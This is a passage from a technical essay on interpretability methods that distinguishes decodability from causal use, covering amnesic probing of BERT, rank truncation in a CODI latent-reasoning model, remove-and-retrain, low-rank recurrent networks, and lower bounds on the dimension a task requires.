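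Huang and Chang ran a network on two images, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A, then copied A's token from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images. Probes could recover the count from such tokens only weakly there. In the final layers, probes recovered it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token had no effect. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

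With three or four objects, copying one object's token raised the count but never restored the full number, so the middle-layer tokens probably carry only rough information about the total. These results come from one trained network and 20 pairs of images, but they still show that neither a strong probe nor a weak one settles whether a network uses a token.

### Erase a property and measure the damage

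Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, to test directly whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from BERT's vectors, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still chose the right word.

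Removing directions could harm the model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
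| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Probes could also decode parts of speech, and erasing that information hurt word prediction much more than random removal did. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and how much erasing a property hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

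The result for phrases depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict. For the results in the table, it did. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of this information to predict a hidden word.

The grammatical-relation result is the hardest to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by only about five points more than that. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct relations and retrained its last layer, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information.

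*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws two requirements from later work. An erasure must remove the whole property, and it must leave unrelated information intact. These requirements can conflict because, as Goldberg, Elazar and their co-author (2026) point out, networks encode many correlated properties, and removing one risks damaging the others. Their remedy is to restrict the edits to the region the network's natural activity occupies.

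### Counting erased directions does not give a dimension

Repeated erasure also produces a count of removed directions, which is easy to mistake for a dimension. Elazar and colleagues counted 820 removed directions in a 768-dimensional space when they erased grammatical relations from the hidden-word vectors. They ran 20 rounds, and each added 41 to the count, one for each label.

Counting only the rounds doesn't fix this. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that rewriting the same information in different coordinates can change the count. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be the sign of S.

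The best linear probe uses the direction (1, 0) in the coordinates (S, N). Removing that direction leaves only N, which is unrelated to the label, so the procedure stops after one round.

Now use the coordinates (S + N, N). No information has changed, because subtracting the second number from the first gives S. The best linear probe therefore uses the direction (1, −1). The direction at right angles to it is (1, 1), along which the remaining value is proportional to

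(S + N) + N = S + 2N

This still contains S, and a second probe can use it to predict about 13% of the label's variance. The procedure therefore needs two rounds, even though one number determines the label. A rank-1 edit could remove the label completely by replacing (S + N, N) with (N, N).

The gap can be larger. In an eight-dimensional example where two dimensions were sufficient, Jin and colleagues needed two rounds in the original coordinates and eight after any of the stretched changes of coordinates they tried. They also ran the procedure on a target made of two numbers, using 4,000 samples and a practical stopping rule. In the original coordinates, all 20 runs stopped after one round. With the equivalent of the S + N mixing above, all 20 continued past the first round, averaging at least 5.75 rounds. A weaker mixing did not change the number of rounds.

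The problem also appeared in a real video model, V-JEPA2. Jin and colleagues erased ten directions that helped detect whether a hand was touching an object, then trained a new classifier. Its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 after changes of coordinates that preserved all the information. An experimenter can make the count consistent by fixing a measure of distance and converting it along with the coordinates, but the data don't determine which measure is right.

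The required rank doesn't have this problem. Multiplying a state by an invertible matrix leaves its rank unchanged, so if the readout reverses the multiplication, the lower bound stays the same.

### The matrix-CODI study

*The Gradient Does Not See Rank* shows how truncation and probing can leave a question unresolved. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. CODI, a training method introduced in 2025, replaces the written steps with a few internal vectors called latent thoughts. During training, the model also processes the written reasoning, and an extra loss encourages its internal state just before the answer to be similar whether it uses the written steps or the latent thoughts.

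In Larson's version of GPT-2, each latent thought passes through Z, one of the 16×16 matrices described earlier, and the readout's output becomes the model's next input. The model repeats this six times before answering. The ProsQA problems describe a network of linked entities and ask which of two entities has a certain property. If each singular direction of Z held a separate line of reasoning, cutting Z to rank 1 should have lowered accuracy on problems that needed several lines.

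Larson truncated the matrices to ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 after training. Accuracy stayed within the 0.6 percentage points mentioned earlier in all four training conditions.

| Task and training | Effective rank of Z | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, with CODI's extra loss | 10.2 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| ProsQA, without it | 12.7 | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| ProsQA, without it or an optional step that multiplies Z by learned matrices | 12.8 | 72.6% | 72.4% |
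| Arithmetic problems | 5.5 | 6.00% | 6.12% |

The arithmetic result is weak evidence because that model had barely learned the task. The three ProsQA runs that ended at effective ranks of 4, 12 and 13 had accuracies of 81.25%, 82.81% and 78.91%. These scores come from 128 test problems, so the best and worst runs were only five problems apart.

Larson first considered whether the readout might explain the flat curves. It was linear, so it passed gradients back to Z by the same rule whatever Z's singular values were. Larson trained four other readouts, three of them nonlinear, including one that received the singular values directly. Truncation still changed accuracy by at most one problem out of 128, although Larson trained each readout only once.

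The later stored-pair experiments give a stronger reason to doubt this explanation. Their readout, Z multiplied by a key, is also linear in Z, but Larson found that effective rank rose with the number of pairs. So a linear readout doesn't prevent training from using more rank when the task requires it.

A linear probe for the correct answer, using all six matrices of Z, reached an AUC of only 0.673. The same kind of probe reached 0.846 on a hidden state from an ordinary GPT-2 that had never trained on ProsQA. That GPT-2 can't have learned to solve these problems, so its score may largely reflect which entities the question mentions. A second probe on Z had to tell the correct answer from the wrong alternative. Its AUC was 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, even though the models answered roughly 80% of the questions correctly.

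### Two explanations for a flat curve

A flat truncation curve can mean that the answer needs only one of Z's directions, or that it doesn't depend on Z at all.

To see whether truncation could tell these apart, Larson tried it on the ordinary GPT-2 from the noise control, which had no matrices or latent thoughts. At the same six positions, just before the answer, Larson took the first 256 numbers of the internal vector, reshaped them into a 16×16 matrix, truncated it and put the numbers back. Average accuracy over three seeds stayed between 78.87% and 79.07% at every rank. The noise had made no clear difference either, so the positions hardly mattered. The curve can therefore be flat simply because the answer doesn't depend on the positions tested.

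Both controls used the ordinary GPT-2, so they don't show whether the matrix model used its matrices. Larson argues that it did, partly because training sent information through Z and partly because the effective rank differed so much between seeds. Neither argument is conclusive. The matrix model could also attend to the original question, so information could bypass Z. And if the answer didn't depend on Z, the loss wouldn't constrain Z's rank, so we might expect the rank to vary between seeds anyway.

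Some of the evidence suggests that the matrices mattered little. The ordinary GPT-2 averaged 81.8% on the same 128 problems, slightly above the matrix model's 81.0%. Larson also cites Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that a related latent-reasoning model scored 96.6% on ProsQA without its latent thoughts and 99.0% with them. A more direct test would replace Z with noise in the matrix model. If accuracy stayed the same, that would suggest the answer didn't depend on Z. If accuracy fell with noise but not with truncation to rank 1, that would suggest Z mattered but one direction was enough.

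Truncation alone can't show whether a model needs a representation of a given dimension, because ProsQA can be solved at rank 1. The table lists the expected results for a perfect model with no learned readout that could rebuild missing directions.

| | Task solvable at rank 1 | Task that needs rank d, with d above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends entirely on Z | The curve can be flat | Performance must fall below rank d |
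| Answer ignores Z | The curve is flat | The curve is flat |

A flat curve on ProsQA is therefore consistent with either explanation. The stored-pair task avoids this ambiguity because it has a proven required rank and all the information needed for the answer passes through one state.

### Truncate after training or cap the rank during training

Success after truncation is more informative than failure. A truncated model is still a model of the same class with a state of rank k, so if it succeeds, rank k is enough for that score and retraining is unnecessary. If it fails, another model might still succeed at the same rank.

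Larson's composition task shows how this can happen. The successful models had 16×16 states with 16 nearly equal singular values, although the task needed only the eight dimensions that held the entities. Truncation to rank 8 would keep the eight largest values, which would be larger than the rest by only tiny amounts. If the directions it kept were unrelated to the entities, it would keep about half of each entity's squared length on average, and after one application the cosine between the old and new answers would be about √(1/2), or 0.71. Recovery at the 0.9 threshold would fall sharply, even though a perfect rank-8 state exists.

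Truncation after training also depends on the choice of coordinates, for much the same reason as the erasure count. Suppose a state has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and the readout multiplies the second direction by ten. The same model could instead store 1 and 1, with a readout that rescales neither. If the second direction carries the answer, truncation to rank 1 always breaks the first version, because it discards the smaller singular value. In the second version the singular values are tied, so truncation could discard either direction and breaks the model only if it discards the second.

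Capping the rank during training allows the same set of rank-k matrices in both versions, and the encoder can learn to make the directions it needs large enough that truncation keeps them. One version may still be easier to train than the other.

| Result at rank k | What follows |
|---|---|
| The truncated model succeeds | Rank k is enough for this score |
| The truncated model fails, but a new model trained under the cap succeeds | Rank k is enough, but the first model did not store its information in a way that survived truncation |
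| Both fail | Either rank k is too small or training failed, and a proof is needed to rule out a solution |

### Retraining after removing pixels

Researchers have used a similar comparison to judge which parts of an image matter to a classifier. One simple method hides the supposedly important pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. But the altered images look unlike the training data, which could lower accuracy even if the hidden pixels were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which alters the training images as well and trains networks on them from scratch.

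ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 76.68% on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images. The original network therefore failed mostly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

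A smaller test shows why a trained model can depend on features that a new one doesn't need. Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features started being removed too. All 16 features shared a source of noise. The original model probably used all of them to cancel it, but a new model could do so with only the four informative ones.

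Similarly, a network with spare dimensions may spread its solution over all of them, so truncation can damage it even if a retrained network would manage with fewer. Unlike ROAR, which specifies which pixels to remove, a rank cap limits only the number of directions and lets training choose them. ROAR also has no proven upper limit on accuracy with the remaining pixels. A network can reach at least 63.53%, and a better one might reach more. In the group task, the ceiling at each rank provides this upper limit.

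Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose explanation they set out to test. If accuracy stays high after they remove a feature and retrain, the original network may have ignored that feature, or the retrained one may have found the same information elsewhere. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the scores, related to how blurry the importance maps are, which can favour some kinds of explanation for the wrong reasons.

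### The costs of a rank cap

Training a new model with a rank cap provides no direct evidence about what an existing model uses. Even if the new model succeeds with a cap of 4, an existing model with an effective rank of 12 might still depend on all 12 directions. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the existing model by erasing information, patching in other activations or truncating its state.

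Training under a cap also changes what the network learns. Below the required rank, the best solution may be one that offers no advantage without the cap. For example, the rank-3 memory shares its error among four pairs, but an uncapped memory can store all four. Studying the rank-3 model would show how a network works with too little space, which may be quite different from how it works with enough.

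A model capped at the required rank can still differ from an uncapped one. The uncapped model may use its spare dimensions for information that helps during training, or leave unused structure in them, as the composition models did. The capped model has no spare dimensions, so it can do neither. If the two models score equally, the spare dimensions weren't needed for good performance, but the models may still compute the answer in different ways.

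A rank sweep also takes more computation, because it requires training a new model for every cap and seed. Larson's 80 group runs were feasible because the models were small. An experimenter can fit many probes to one model's saved activity and truncate its state at every rank without retraining it. Probes and truncation are therefore sensible first steps, and if the truncated model still succeeds at the rank in question, the sweep may be unnecessary.

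## Use rank caps where no lower bound is proved

Few tasks have a proven minimum dimension. An experimenter can still lower the rank cap until training fails. But the smallest rank that works is only an upper bound on the rank the task needs, because training may have missed a lower-rank solution.

Extra runs do little to close this gap. If 30 independent runs at rank 4 all fail, the training procedure probably succeeds less than about 10% of the time, but a perfect rank-4 solution could still exist. Without a proof, there is also no known upper limit on the score at a given rank, so the experimenter can't tell how close a failed model came to the best possible score, or detect a leak from a score above the limit.

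A hand-built solution can show that a given rank is sufficient. If someone writes down weights that solve the task at rank 4, then the failed training runs at rank 4 missed a solution that exists.

### Recurrent networks of minimal rank

Neuroscientists use recurrent networks with low-rank connections as simple models of brain circuits. Let x be the activity of the neurons and J the matrix of connections between them. If J has rank 1, it has the form mnᵀ, so the input that the neurons receive from each other always points along m. The activity therefore has the form

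x(t) = κ(t)m + v₁(t)I₁ + v₂(t)I₂ + …

Here κ is a latent variable, a single number that the network can update and hold. Each external input enters along its own direction Iₗ, and vₗ is a smoothed copy of that input. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) found that rank 1 was enough for its task, but the trained network had four input directions, so its activity could occupy five dimensions. The rank of the connections limits the number of latent variables, not the dimension of the activity. The two can differ much more when the inputs vary in many directions, as Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025) show in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*.

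One latent variable can add up evidence. In a linear network with a single input, κ changes at the rate

−κ + (n·m)κ + (n·I)v

If n·m = 1, the first two terms cancel and κ accumulates the input over time. The network can then judge, for example, whether a noisy cloud of dots drifts mostly left or right. Rank 1 is also enough when a cue indicates which of two signals to weigh. Networks have learned to compare two stimuli across a delay, or to judge whether they match, at rank 2 but no lower.

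The linear equation suggests why one latent variable, κ, is not enough for delayed comparison. After a brief stimulus, the response of κ can persist or fade, but it never changes sign. Once the traces v have faded, κ is therefore a weighted sum of the two stimuli, with both weights of the same sign. If the weights are equal, a 3 followed by a 5 leaves the same value as a 5 followed by a 3, so κ doesn't determine which stimulus was larger. Two latent variables that fade at different rates solve the problem, because their difference can give the first stimulus a positive weight and the second a negative weight.

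This proof applies to linear networks that receive both stimuli along the same direction and respond after the traces have faded. If the stimuli arrive along different directions, n can give them opposite signs, and rank 1 is enough. In a nonlinear network, the effect of the second stimulus can depend on the current value of κ, so the proof does not rule out rank 1. The networks that neuroscientists train are usually nonlinear, so 2 remains an upper bound on the rank they need.

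Some tasks also need distinct populations, meaning groups of neurons whose connections follow different statistical patterns, so rank alone doesn't describe these solutions. Suppose signals A and B both push κ, and a cue indicates which one matters. In the simplest rank-1 network with one population, a cue that makes the neurons less responsive weakens A and B by the same factor, so their relative influence stays the same and the network can't switch between them. A rank-1 network with two populations can switch, because A can reach κ through one group and B through the other, and a cue that quiets the second group removes most of B's influence.

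Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that a network of rank R with enough populations can approximate any dynamical system of R variables, that is, any rule by which R numbers change over time. A single population strongly restricts which rules the network can approximate. So if a one-population network fails to train at rank 1, it may need another population rather than another dimension.

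### Similar accuracy, different strategies

A low rank can also be enough for a good score but change the method the network uses to reach it. In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, Redman, Dinc and colleagues (2026) trained networks to chase a moving target around a square arena one metre wide. Each network received both starting positions and then only the target's velocity, and its output set the pursuer's velocity. Training minimised the distance between pursuer and target at the end of the trial. The target wandered almost at random on 75% of trials, and on the rest it took a familiar route from one of four starting points to the opposite wall and then along that wall.

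Redman and colleagues tested whether the networks predicted where the target would go by comparing them with a reactive pursuer that always heads for the target's current position at the network's speed. The table gives results for networks without a rank limit.

| Trials | Median final distance, network | Median final distance, reactive pursuer | Average gap between their paths, as a share of path length |
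|---|---|---|---|
| Near-random | 5.4 cm | 6.2 cm | 22% |
| Familiar route | 1.8 cm | 7.7 cm | 40% |

A different path could be worse, so the researchers also measured how far each path strayed from the straight line between the pursuer's start and the target's final position. An agent that knew in advance where the target would end up would follow that line. The networks stayed closer to it than the reactive pursuer did, especially on familiar routes.

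They then capped the rank of the recurrent weights at values from 10 to 1,000 and trained 30 networks at each value. Networks of every rank chased the target well, and the higher ranks were only slightly more accurate, but the strategy changed with rank. On one familiar route, a rank-20 network took almost the same path as the reactive pursuer, while a rank-900 network went ahead to the wall where the target was going. Across trials, paths became straighter as the rank rose.

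The final distance showed only that rank 10 was enough for catching the target. Many networks can fit the same task, and *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary training as yielding "a single point in a vast space of task-compatible solutions". A rank cap can change which of these solutions training reaches, even if it leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

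Redman and colleagues go further and conclude that high-dimensional structure is necessary for predictive pursuit. Some of their evidence supports a role for rank. When they held rank fixed and varied the number of neurons, the networks' behaviour stayed similar, so rank mattered more than size. Linear decoders recovered the distance to the target at every rank, but recovered the absolute positions of pursuer and target more accurately at higher ranks. A network that plans a shortcut would probably use those positions, but being able to decode them doesn't show that the network uses them.

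The effect of rank disappeared when training minimised the average distance over the whole trial instead of the final distance. Networks of every rank then became more reactive, so high rank alone doesn't produce prediction.

The study doesn't rule out a predictive network of low rank, and a rough count suggests that one could exist. To predict the target's route, a network might track six variables, fewer than the lowest rank tested: two coordinates for the pursuer, two for the target, the time left and which familiar route the target is on. By the theorem of Beiran and colleagues, a rank-10 network with enough populations should be able to approximate a strategy with so few variables, although the networks in the study may have been too small. Training may therefore have led the low-rank networks to a reactive strategy even if they could have implemented a predictive one.

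### A narrow layer for beliefs

An agent that can't see everything relevant to its choices has to remember what it has learned. The ideal memory is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden situation. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested how wide a layer an agent needs to hold such a belief. It used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

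They varied the width in one task, the oracle bandit. The agent has six turns and eleven options. One of the first ten options pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning option's number, so a payment of 0.3 means that option 3 is the winning option. The best plan is to choose the oracle once and then the winning option five times.

A recurrent encoder compresses everything the agent has seen into a narrow layer, and training makes that layer useful for predicting the next observation and reward. The policy network chooses actions from this layer alone. Kuo and colleagues varied the layer's dimension from 1 to 32. To compare the layer with the ideal belief state, they trained one small network to translate the agent's states into ideal beliefs and another to translate back, and measured both networks' errors.

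At dimensions of 2 or less, the states matched the ideal beliefs poorly, and the agents fell short of the best possible return (total reward). At dimensions above 2 and up to 32, the match was good. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the layer has to be larger than the task's complexity, which they put at about 2. They don't prove this figure, and they define the belief state for this task as ten probabilities, one for each option that might be the winner.

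Neither 2 nor 10 is a lower bound for this agent. If it follows the best plan, it can have only eleven different beliefs, one before the oracle answers and one for each of the ten possible winners afterwards. A single number can label all eleven, for example 0 before the answer and the winner's number afterwards. The policy network can turn that number into a choice using the earlier scoring rule, which picks the nearest label on a line. A nonlinear translator can also turn it into the ten probabilities.

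So one dimension is enough in principle, and the failures at low dimensions must come from training or limited precision. During training, the prediction networks receive a noisy sample of the latent variables. Noise makes eleven points harder to keep apart on a line than in a space with more dimensions, which may explain why slightly more dimensions helped. The dimension count is also uncertain because each latent variable uses two numbers in the layer, a mean and a variance, so a layer with two numbers would hold only one latent variable.

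### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With a modulus P of 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on this task sometimes fit all their training examples long before they can add new pairs, a delay called grokking. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (Acharya and Dhakal, 2026) studied this delay in networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Each network learned to represent each input number as a list of V numbers, called an embedding.

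Acharya and Dhakal varied V and P and trained each network for up to a million steps. They counted a network as successful if it answered more than 99% of new pairs correctly. Training failed when V was roughly P or less. They interpret this as a limit of representation, because they say the solution needs P separate waves, or Fourier modes, and a narrow embedding has no room for them.

A hand-built network shows that V = 1 is enough. Represent each number by itself, so that the inputs a and b have the embeddings a and b. Let s = a + b, and let relu replace negative numbers with 0, as before. The first hidden layer can compute

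relu(s), relu(s − P + 1) and relu(s − P)

The second value minus the third is 0 if s is less than P and 1 otherwise. The correct answer is therefore

c = relu(s) − P[relu(s − P + 1) − relu(s − P)]

For P = 12, a = 9 and b = 5, the three values are 14, 3 and 2, which combine to give 14 − 12(3 − 2) = 2. The second hidden layer can compute c, and the output layer can give each possible answer j the score 2jc − j², which is highest at j = c. This network uses one embedding dimension and works for every modulus, but it needs constant terms in the first hidden layer and the output layer. Without them, a second embedding dimension fixed at 1 could supply the constant, and the hidden layers could pass it along.

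The boundary near V = P must therefore be a limit of training for this design. The hand-built network's weights grow with P, and training uses weight decay, which penalises large weights, so gradient descent is unlikely to find this solution. Wider embeddings may also make learning easier. When V is at least P, all the embedding vectors can be linearly independent, so the first layer can change its response to one number without changing its response to the others.

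Other results in the paper also fit poorly with a need for P dimensions. Acharya and Dhakal describe the general solution as a rotation at a constant frequency, which takes two dimensions. At P = 97, the learned embeddings formed a clear circle when projected onto their two main directions, although smaller directions may also have mattered. Training also failed for moduli below 23. If the number of waves were the obstacle, small moduli should have been the easiest at any width. They may be hard because they provide so few examples. P = 17 has only 289 ordered pairs, compared with 9,409 for P = 97.

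### Limits on weight updates

Most rank sweeps take too much compute to run on large language models, but researchers can limit how training changes an existing model. Shen, Li and colleagues did this in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) for two ways of teaching a model to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce fixed demonstrations. In on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token (a word or piece of a word). The student was Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and the teacher had 32 billion.

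About 20% of the way through training, they computed how much each weight matrix had changed so far and found the 16 input directions in which it had changed most. Let V₁₆ be the matrix with these directions as its columns. For the rest of training, they replaced each gradient g by

gV₁₆V₁₆ᵀ

which removes every part of the gradient outside those directions. On-policy distillation performed about as well as before on a set of mathematics competition problems, while supervised fine-tuning got worse. Tests on other reasoning benchmarks showed the same pattern.

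This result is about the updates, not the model's representations, since a low-rank change to full-rank weights doesn't cap the rank of a state. Even the total update can have a rank above 16, because the first 20% of training had no rank limit.

The optimiser can weaken the limit further. Shen and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Its first step roughly replaces each entry with its sign. This can raise the rank of a matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1, −1), (1, −1, −3) and (5, 3, 1) has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3. If the projection applies only to the gradient before this rescaling, the update can fall outside the 16 directions.

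The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. Distillation started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and it ran for about 300 steps. Fine-tuning started from the base model and ran for about 5,000 steps, with an initial learning rate ten times as high. Its updates also kept spreading into more directions during training, while the stable rank of the distillation updates stayed within a narrow range. Shen and colleagues chose a cap of 16 because it was slightly below the effective dimension of the distillation updates at that point, so the cap was probably tighter for fine-tuning.

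For distillation, the result is good evidence that those 16 directions were enough for the remaining training, as Shen and colleagues conclude. For fine-tuning, it shows only that the 16 directions chosen early were poor ones. A cap that let the 16 directions change during training might have caused less damage.

### What a test of necessity would need

For recurrent networks, a memory task could provide the missing lower bound. The network receives a random point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and must output that point after a long blank delay. Once noise has swamped the traces of the input, a network of rank d−1 can store the point only in its d−1 latent variables. These variables depend continuously on the point, so by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some pair of opposite points on the ball's surface gives all of them the same values. The two points are 2 apart, so the output for at least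 one of them is wrong by at least 1.

This bound holds for nonlinear networks and any number of populations. A rank-d network can store each coordinate in a separate latent variable, so the required rank is exactly d. The experimenter could train networks of rank d−1, d and d+1. The score should be the largest error over the ball, because a network of rank d−1 might still have a small average error.

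The same idea would work for the belief layer. The hidden fact could be a point in a d-dimensional ball instead of one of ten options. The agent would learn the point once and then have to return to it on every turn. To do this accurately everywhere, the policy would need at least d numbers, counting the variances as well as the means. Alternatively, the task could keep the ten options but require a fixed linear readout to return all ten probabilities. The ten beliefs that put all the probability on one option are linearly independent, so the layer would need ten dimensions, or nine if the readout could add a constant.

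The pursuit study needs a score for prediction as well as capture, and a proof of how well a network of each rank could do on that score. An easier first step would be to train a rank-20 network to copy the paths of a rank-900 one. If it succeeded, rank 20 would be enough for the predictive strategy, and the original difference would be due to which strategy training tends to produce at each rank. If it failed, the question would remain open.

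No one can prove that modular addition needs an embedding of about P dimensions, because the hand-built network is a counterexample. Training from that network, or from a narrow version of the circular solution, would show whether gradient descent can stay at a solution it doesn't find from random weights. Testing whether P dimensions are necessary would require a different readout. For example, if a fixed linear map had to turn the state into a different target vector for each of the P answers, and those vectors were linearly independent, the state would need P dimensions.

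The rank of a weight update has a lower bound of the same form as the one for stored pairs. Suppose a single linear layer must change its outputs for r linearly independent inputs, the columns of X, and the required changes, the columns of C, are also linearly independent. The update ΔW must satisfy ΔW X = C, so its rank is at least r. An experimenter could cap the rank of the total update at r−1, r and r+1, provided that both training methods start from the same model and neither has its update directions fixed in advance. But in a deep network, other layers can produce some of the required changes, so the bound for one layer doesn't apply to the whole model.
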